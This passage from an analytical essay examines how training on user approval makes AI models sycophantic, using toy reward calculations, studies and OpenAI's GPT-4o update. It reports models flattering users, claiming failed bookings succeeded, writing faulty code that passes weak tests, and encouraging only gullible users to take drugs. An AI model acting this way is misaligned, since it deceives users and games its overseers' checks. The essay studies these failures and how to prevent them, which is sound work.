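The average reward is then 0.7 and the average benefit of a draft is 0.6. With the average reward as the baseline, frank drafts score −0.1 on average and flattering ones 0.1, so each update makes flattering drafts more common. If training continues until the agent writes only flattering drafts, the average reward rises to 0.8, so a developer who tracked only the reward would see steady improvement, but the average benefit falls to 0.2. Regret doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If only the drafts that users accept count toward the benefit, it falls from 0.38 to 0.16 per e-mail.

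The general argument behind this example has four premises:

1. Training raises the approval that the agent can expect.
2. Approval at the moment of choice departs from benefit in predictable ways.
3. The agent can find those ways.
4. Nothing else in training outweighs them.

### Whether training raises real approval

RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model might keep the agent from moving far towards flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what this penalty can prevent. If training reaches its optimum, the new policy is

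π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(k · r(s, a))

where π₀ is the original policy, and k is larger when the penalty is smaller. Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the toy case with k = 10, the odds of a flattering draft rise by a factor of exp(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4, which takes its share from 50% to 88%. If the original policy flatters only 2% of the time, the share rises to 13%. The penalty limits how much flattery training adds, but doesn't reverse the direction. Only a policy that never flatters at all would stay as it was.

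Training can increase flattery even when flattery earns less reward on average than frankness. Suppose frank drafts always earn 0.6, while nine in ten flattering drafts are clumsy and earn 0.4, and the tenth earns 1. Flattery averages 0.46. Light training (k = 1) lowers flattery's share of drafts from 50% to 47%, but heavier training (k = 10) raises it to 85%, because it strongly favors the few flattering drafts that earn 1. A developer who tested for flattery after light training could wrongly conclude that more training would be safe.

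The first premise is also open to doubt because an agent trained on a reward model's predictions might learn tricks that raise the predicted approval but don't fool real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models of that period. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

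Real approval rose by 6.0 points for answers when the reward model was trained on judgments of similar answers, by 9.4 points when it was trained on general chat preferences, and by 14.3 points for programs. The share of correct work barely changed, but judges became more likely to accept wrong work. The acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under the first reward model, and the rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 points.

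These models' answers fit the definition of flattery because they won approval at the expense of truth, even though the models hadn't learned to praise or agree with anyone. The models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, a setup that imitated how the students checked code. It learned to write faulty programs that passed the students' own tests. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but an agent's users are often in a hurry too.

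### Where approval departs from benefit

An agent learns to flatter only if users' approval is biased in a predictable way. If users approved bad drafts at random, no kind of bad draft would be approved more often than a good one. To look for such a bias, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

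Bhattacharjee and colleagues give more reason to doubt that people generally prefer flattery. They graded how strongly each reply agreed with the user in three large collections of human choices. The choices in Anthropic's HH-RLHF come from paid workers, those in Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and those in Community Alignment from people in five countries who each chose among four replies. The gap in the table is how much more often, in percentage points, people preferred the more agreeable reply to the less agreeable one.

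| Collection | More agreeable reply preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable reply preferred | Overall gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of people's preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right, and in those cases it rewards honest agreement. But visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured, by 23.4 points, replies that endorsed invalid moral claims, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured replies that didn't. The bias therefore depends on who chooses, what they see and how the question is asked.

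This counts against the claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that the problem lies in the form of the question. The paper argues that asking which reply is better discards most of what a person values but keeps agreement, because agreement correlates with perceived quality, so no amount of preference data can remove the bias. If the form alone caused the bias, Community Alignment should show it about as strongly as the other collections.

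A small average bias toward agreement can have a large effect when training is strong. If people choose a reply that agrees with them over one that corrects them 56% of the time, the choice model assigns the agreeing reply a reward 0.24 higher. With k = 10, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by about 11.

Shapira and colleagues proved that, if the choice model fits, the reward model scores agreeing replies higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of people picking the agreeing reply are positive. A few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many weak ones. Suppose people pick the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. The average is negative, so the reward model scores correction higher on average, even though people preferred agreement in most pairs.

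To see how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The correcting replies scored higher on most prompts, so training on these rewards should reduce flattery there.

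An agent's own users may be more biased towards agreement than paid raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the reward favours agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because that person holds any misconception the prompt expresses. The user with the late report, for example, is judging drafts about their own mistake. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the conjecture, but if it is right, it would affect every method that learns from users' picks and acceptances.

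### How an agent finds the gap

Flattery should be hard to learn if the agent starts out frank, because it has to try a flattering reply before it can be rewarded for one. It also has to recognise which people would approve. The agent usually has no information about paid raters, but an assistant's users reveal a lot about themselves.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected feedback on the newest version and trained it again. The starting model, Llama 3 8B, had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations.

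Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win approval. When a booking tool failed, the simulated users couldn't see the failed tool call and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In political conversations it endorsed the user's opinion, however extreme, and in therapy-like conversations it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

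In another version of the therapy test, only 2% of users approved of such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This can happen because flattering the 2% raises the average reward without lowering it for the rest.

Language models played all the users. The descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible, which made them easy to recognise, but the effect persisted with other cues. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback isn't typical of real users, but argue that a small minority who respond this way is enough to produce the effect. The result shows that an agent trained with a simple method can find such users, but not how many there are or how often a deployed agent would find them.

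Deployed assistants often have information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, answered about 3,300 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. Placing a paragraph about the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about someone else had little effect.

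The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The test shows that these models respond to the kind of cue that Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit. But the users were synthetic and the test didn't involve training, so it can't show that the models learned the habit from approval.

### What could outweigh approval

A second reward can reverse the outcome of the toy case. If it measured benefit exactly and had weight w, the frank draft would score 0.6 + w and the flattering one 0.8 + 0.2w, so the frank draft would win with any weight above 0.25. But if the second reward rated the frank draft only 0.05 higher than the flattering one, the weight would have to be above 4 for the frank draft to win.

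Evidence from open models suggests that training on approval often isn't the main influence on flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The developers trained each model first to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on comparisons between replies. The tests measured how often a model gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions and protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

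That made nine combinations of model and test. Training on comparisons raised the flattery score in four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The scores after supervised fine-tuning were at least 92% of those after training on comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many training examples.

The study is a good reason not to assume that flattery begins with training on approval. But the example answers often came from more advanced models that had been trained on human preferences, so approval may have contributed indirectly. The preferred replies in the comparison data also activated an internal pattern linked to flattery more strongly than the rejected ones did. And none of the models studied was trained on live approval from its own users, who may be more biased than the sources of the comparison data.

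Different kinds of flattery may start at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only learned to predict text gave some weight to a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and more if a professor suggested it than if an unreliable stranger did. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", these models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave up correct answers more often.

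This second behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Training on comparisons then reduced it in one family of models and increased it in another. So imitation isn't a safe alternative to approval, especially if the developer chooses examples based on what users accepted.

The range of results on Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test also shows that flattery isn't inevitable. When the 14 models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Something in the training of the best models kept the rate close to zero, but the test can't identify what. The four premises describe a pressure that training on approval creates, and the developer's other choices help determine whether that pressure leads to flattery.

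### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a change to those choices went wrong in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

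The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users' feedback can favour agreeable replies, and the company thinks it probably increased the flattery. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's account fits the toy calculation with two rewards, in which the outcome can flip once the weight on approval passes a threshold.

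The checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it wasn't an independent check.

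OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights of the rewards or a comparison with and without the thumbs data. The company also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and it reports that memory can worsen flattery in some cases. The episode is good evidence that an approval reward can contribute to flattery in a real product, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs reward contributed in this case.

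### Whether a menu protects the user

When the agent offers several drafts, the user can reject the flattering one and pick the frank one. But the user's pick is also a form of approval, so an agent trained on these picks can learn to offer only flattering drafts.

The choice model from the section on menus shows how this happens. In the toy case, users offered a single draft and a "none of these" button choose the draft 60% of the time if it is frank and 80% of the time if it is flattering. With the button's weight set at 1, the frank draft has a weight of 1.5 and the flattering draft a weight of 4. The table shows the results for three drafts, counting the benefit as 0 when the user presses the button.

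| Flattering drafts on the menu | Chance that the user picks a draft | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.18 |

Each time the agent replaces a frank draft with a flattering one, its reward goes up but the user benefits less. If all three drafts are flattering, the user can blame the client's brief, staff or patience, but none of the drafts contains an apology. Scoring the drafts against each other doesn't help, because the most flattering one then tends to score highest.

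The model assumes that seeing the drafts side by side doesn't change what the user thinks of them, but an apology next to two angry replies might make the user reconsider. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also saw two replies together, and they still favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Participants in Community Alignment didn't favour such agreement, so comparing replies probably protects some people against flattery in some settings.

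Generating more drafts can increase flattery if a reward model selects from them before the user sees any. Suppose half of all drafts flatter and the reward model always scores those higher. A single draft will be flattering 50% of the time, but the best-scoring of five will be flattering 97% of the time. Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of selection with real reward models. Picking from more replies increased flattery on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased it on prompts where the reward favoured correction.

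A designer could reserve one place on the menu for a frank draft and exclude that place from training on picks. In the toy case, this keeps the average benefit at 0.30 instead of 0.18. But the designer would need some way other than approval to tell which draft is frank.

### What flattery does to users

Training on approval would discourage flattery if users soon noticed it and turned against it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using questions about personal conflicts and behaviour. Across 11 models, AI affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take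 their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and criticised the park.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. A possible reason, according to the study's 2025 preprint, is that flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The experiments measured stated intentions, and people may act differently when they next meet the other person.

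Participants nevertheless rated the flattering model's replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The effects weren't limited to people who were vulnerable or new to the technology. A developer can't rely on satisfaction, trust or repeat use to reveal flattery, since the flattering model scored higher on all three in these experiments.

### Rewards that come after the consequences

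If immediate approval is misleading, a developer can ask for approval later. *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulation of what happens after they take the agent's advice before asking for a rating. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this method significantly increased users' utility compared with immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. The researchers also found some evidence that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training.

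In the toy case, suppose users who learn the consequences would approve the apology 90% of the time and the flattering draft 30% of the time. If users learn the consequences in a share h of cases, the apology's approval rate is 0.6 + 0.3h and the flattering draft's is 0.8 − 0.5h. The apology's rate is higher once h is above 0.25, so hindsight can work even if most consequences stay hidden.

However, a wrong simulation could teach the agent the wrong lesson. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the client will back down, evaluators will reward the draft that blames the client. *RLHS* also predicts difficulty with events that unfold in several stages, because a simple query to the simulator may miss how one stage leads to the next.

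Training on real outcomes avoids this problem, but outcomes arrive late and depend on more than the agent's work. The client may leave because of the price even if the apology was good. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. But even long-term satisfaction can reward bad advice if users never learn that it harmed them. A person who didn't apologise after a quarrel may remain satisfied with the assistant that took their side.

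An outcome that a program can check is less open to flattery, as long as the check is thorough. The check in Wen and colleagues' experiment wasn't thorough, because it used only two easy tests per program, while the full sets averaged 34 tests.

Using checkable rewards on some tasks also doesn't remove flattery from others. One of Yang and colleagues' models, OLMo 3, was trained on comparisons and then, in a final stage, with rewards that a program could verify. Its rate of echoing users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during that final stage, more than in any earlier one. The cause is unclear, but rewarding a model for correct answers to maths problems doesn't reward it for being frank about politics.

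### Penalties and filters

A designer can also subtract reward for flattery directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing it:

λ = max{0, (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(k · r) over the original policy's flattering replies, and m₀ is the same average over its frank ones. In the toy case, λ is 0.2, which cancels the flattering draft's lead in approval. The agent then keeps writing each draft half the time, and the average benefit stays at 0.6 instead of falling towards 0.2. Making flattery rarer than it was before training requires a larger penalty. With k = 10, a penalty of 0.4 lowers the flattering draft's share to 12%.

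Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with this penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who reduced flattery by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward they used to select the best of several replies. No one has tested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

The penalty also needs a detector that can identify when the assistant agrees with a user who is wrong. If the penalty applied to all agreement, the assistant would learn to contradict users who are right. If the detector caught only open agreement, the assistant could learn to hint at its approval or leave out bad news.

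Williams and colleagues saw a similar shift when they filtered feedback. They used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every test. In the booking test, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. For example, it questioned whether they wanted to travel given the weather.

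Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped little in the therapy test, even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could have given developers false confidence.

A developer might instead give more weight to feedback from cases where the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and balancing preference data in this way, but they didn't train a model on the balanced data.

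Replacing users with a language model as judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views, although nobody had asked for that. For each value, they then trained one small model on its instructions and another on instructions that favoured the opposite value.

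After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposite values and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The difference between opposed instructions was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points, and the average difference was still growing when training ended. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. In this experiment, a badly written instruction therefore posed a modest risk of flattery, which a developer can reduce by reading the instructions.

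### Testing before release

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process, to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and to block a release over a model's behaviour even if users like the model. The flattery tests can catch flattery that training failed to prevent, but only if they include the situations where it occurs.

Williams and colleagues ran existing tests of flattery and toxic language on their trained models. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change at all. Reading a random sample of conversations can also miss the harm. A sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of the susceptible 2%, and including two or three would barely change the average rating. The developer would need to look separately at conversations where approval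 was high but an independent judge rated the reply poorly.

Methods that read a model's internal activity haven't replaced such tests so far. Wen and colleagues tried one that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

A low score for changing answers can also be misleading. In Yao and colleagues' analysis, a model changes its answer only if the user's claim moves it by more than the lead of its own answer, both measured in log-odds. If a claim moves two models equally, by 2, the one with a lead of 1 will change its answer but the one with a lead of 3 will not. Training after the first stage increased the typical lead by a factor of about two to twenty, so many of the later models looked more resistant when the claim came with the question.

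The models often changed their answers when the user made the claim in reply to them. When the user suggested a different option after they had answered, all three later versions of OLMo 2 abandoned even the correct answers they had held most firmly. Tests of an assistant should therefore include several turns of conversation, and should be run both with and without the information it has about the user. For the late report, testers could give the assistant the same facts once from the user's side and once from the client's, and check whether it blames the same party both times.
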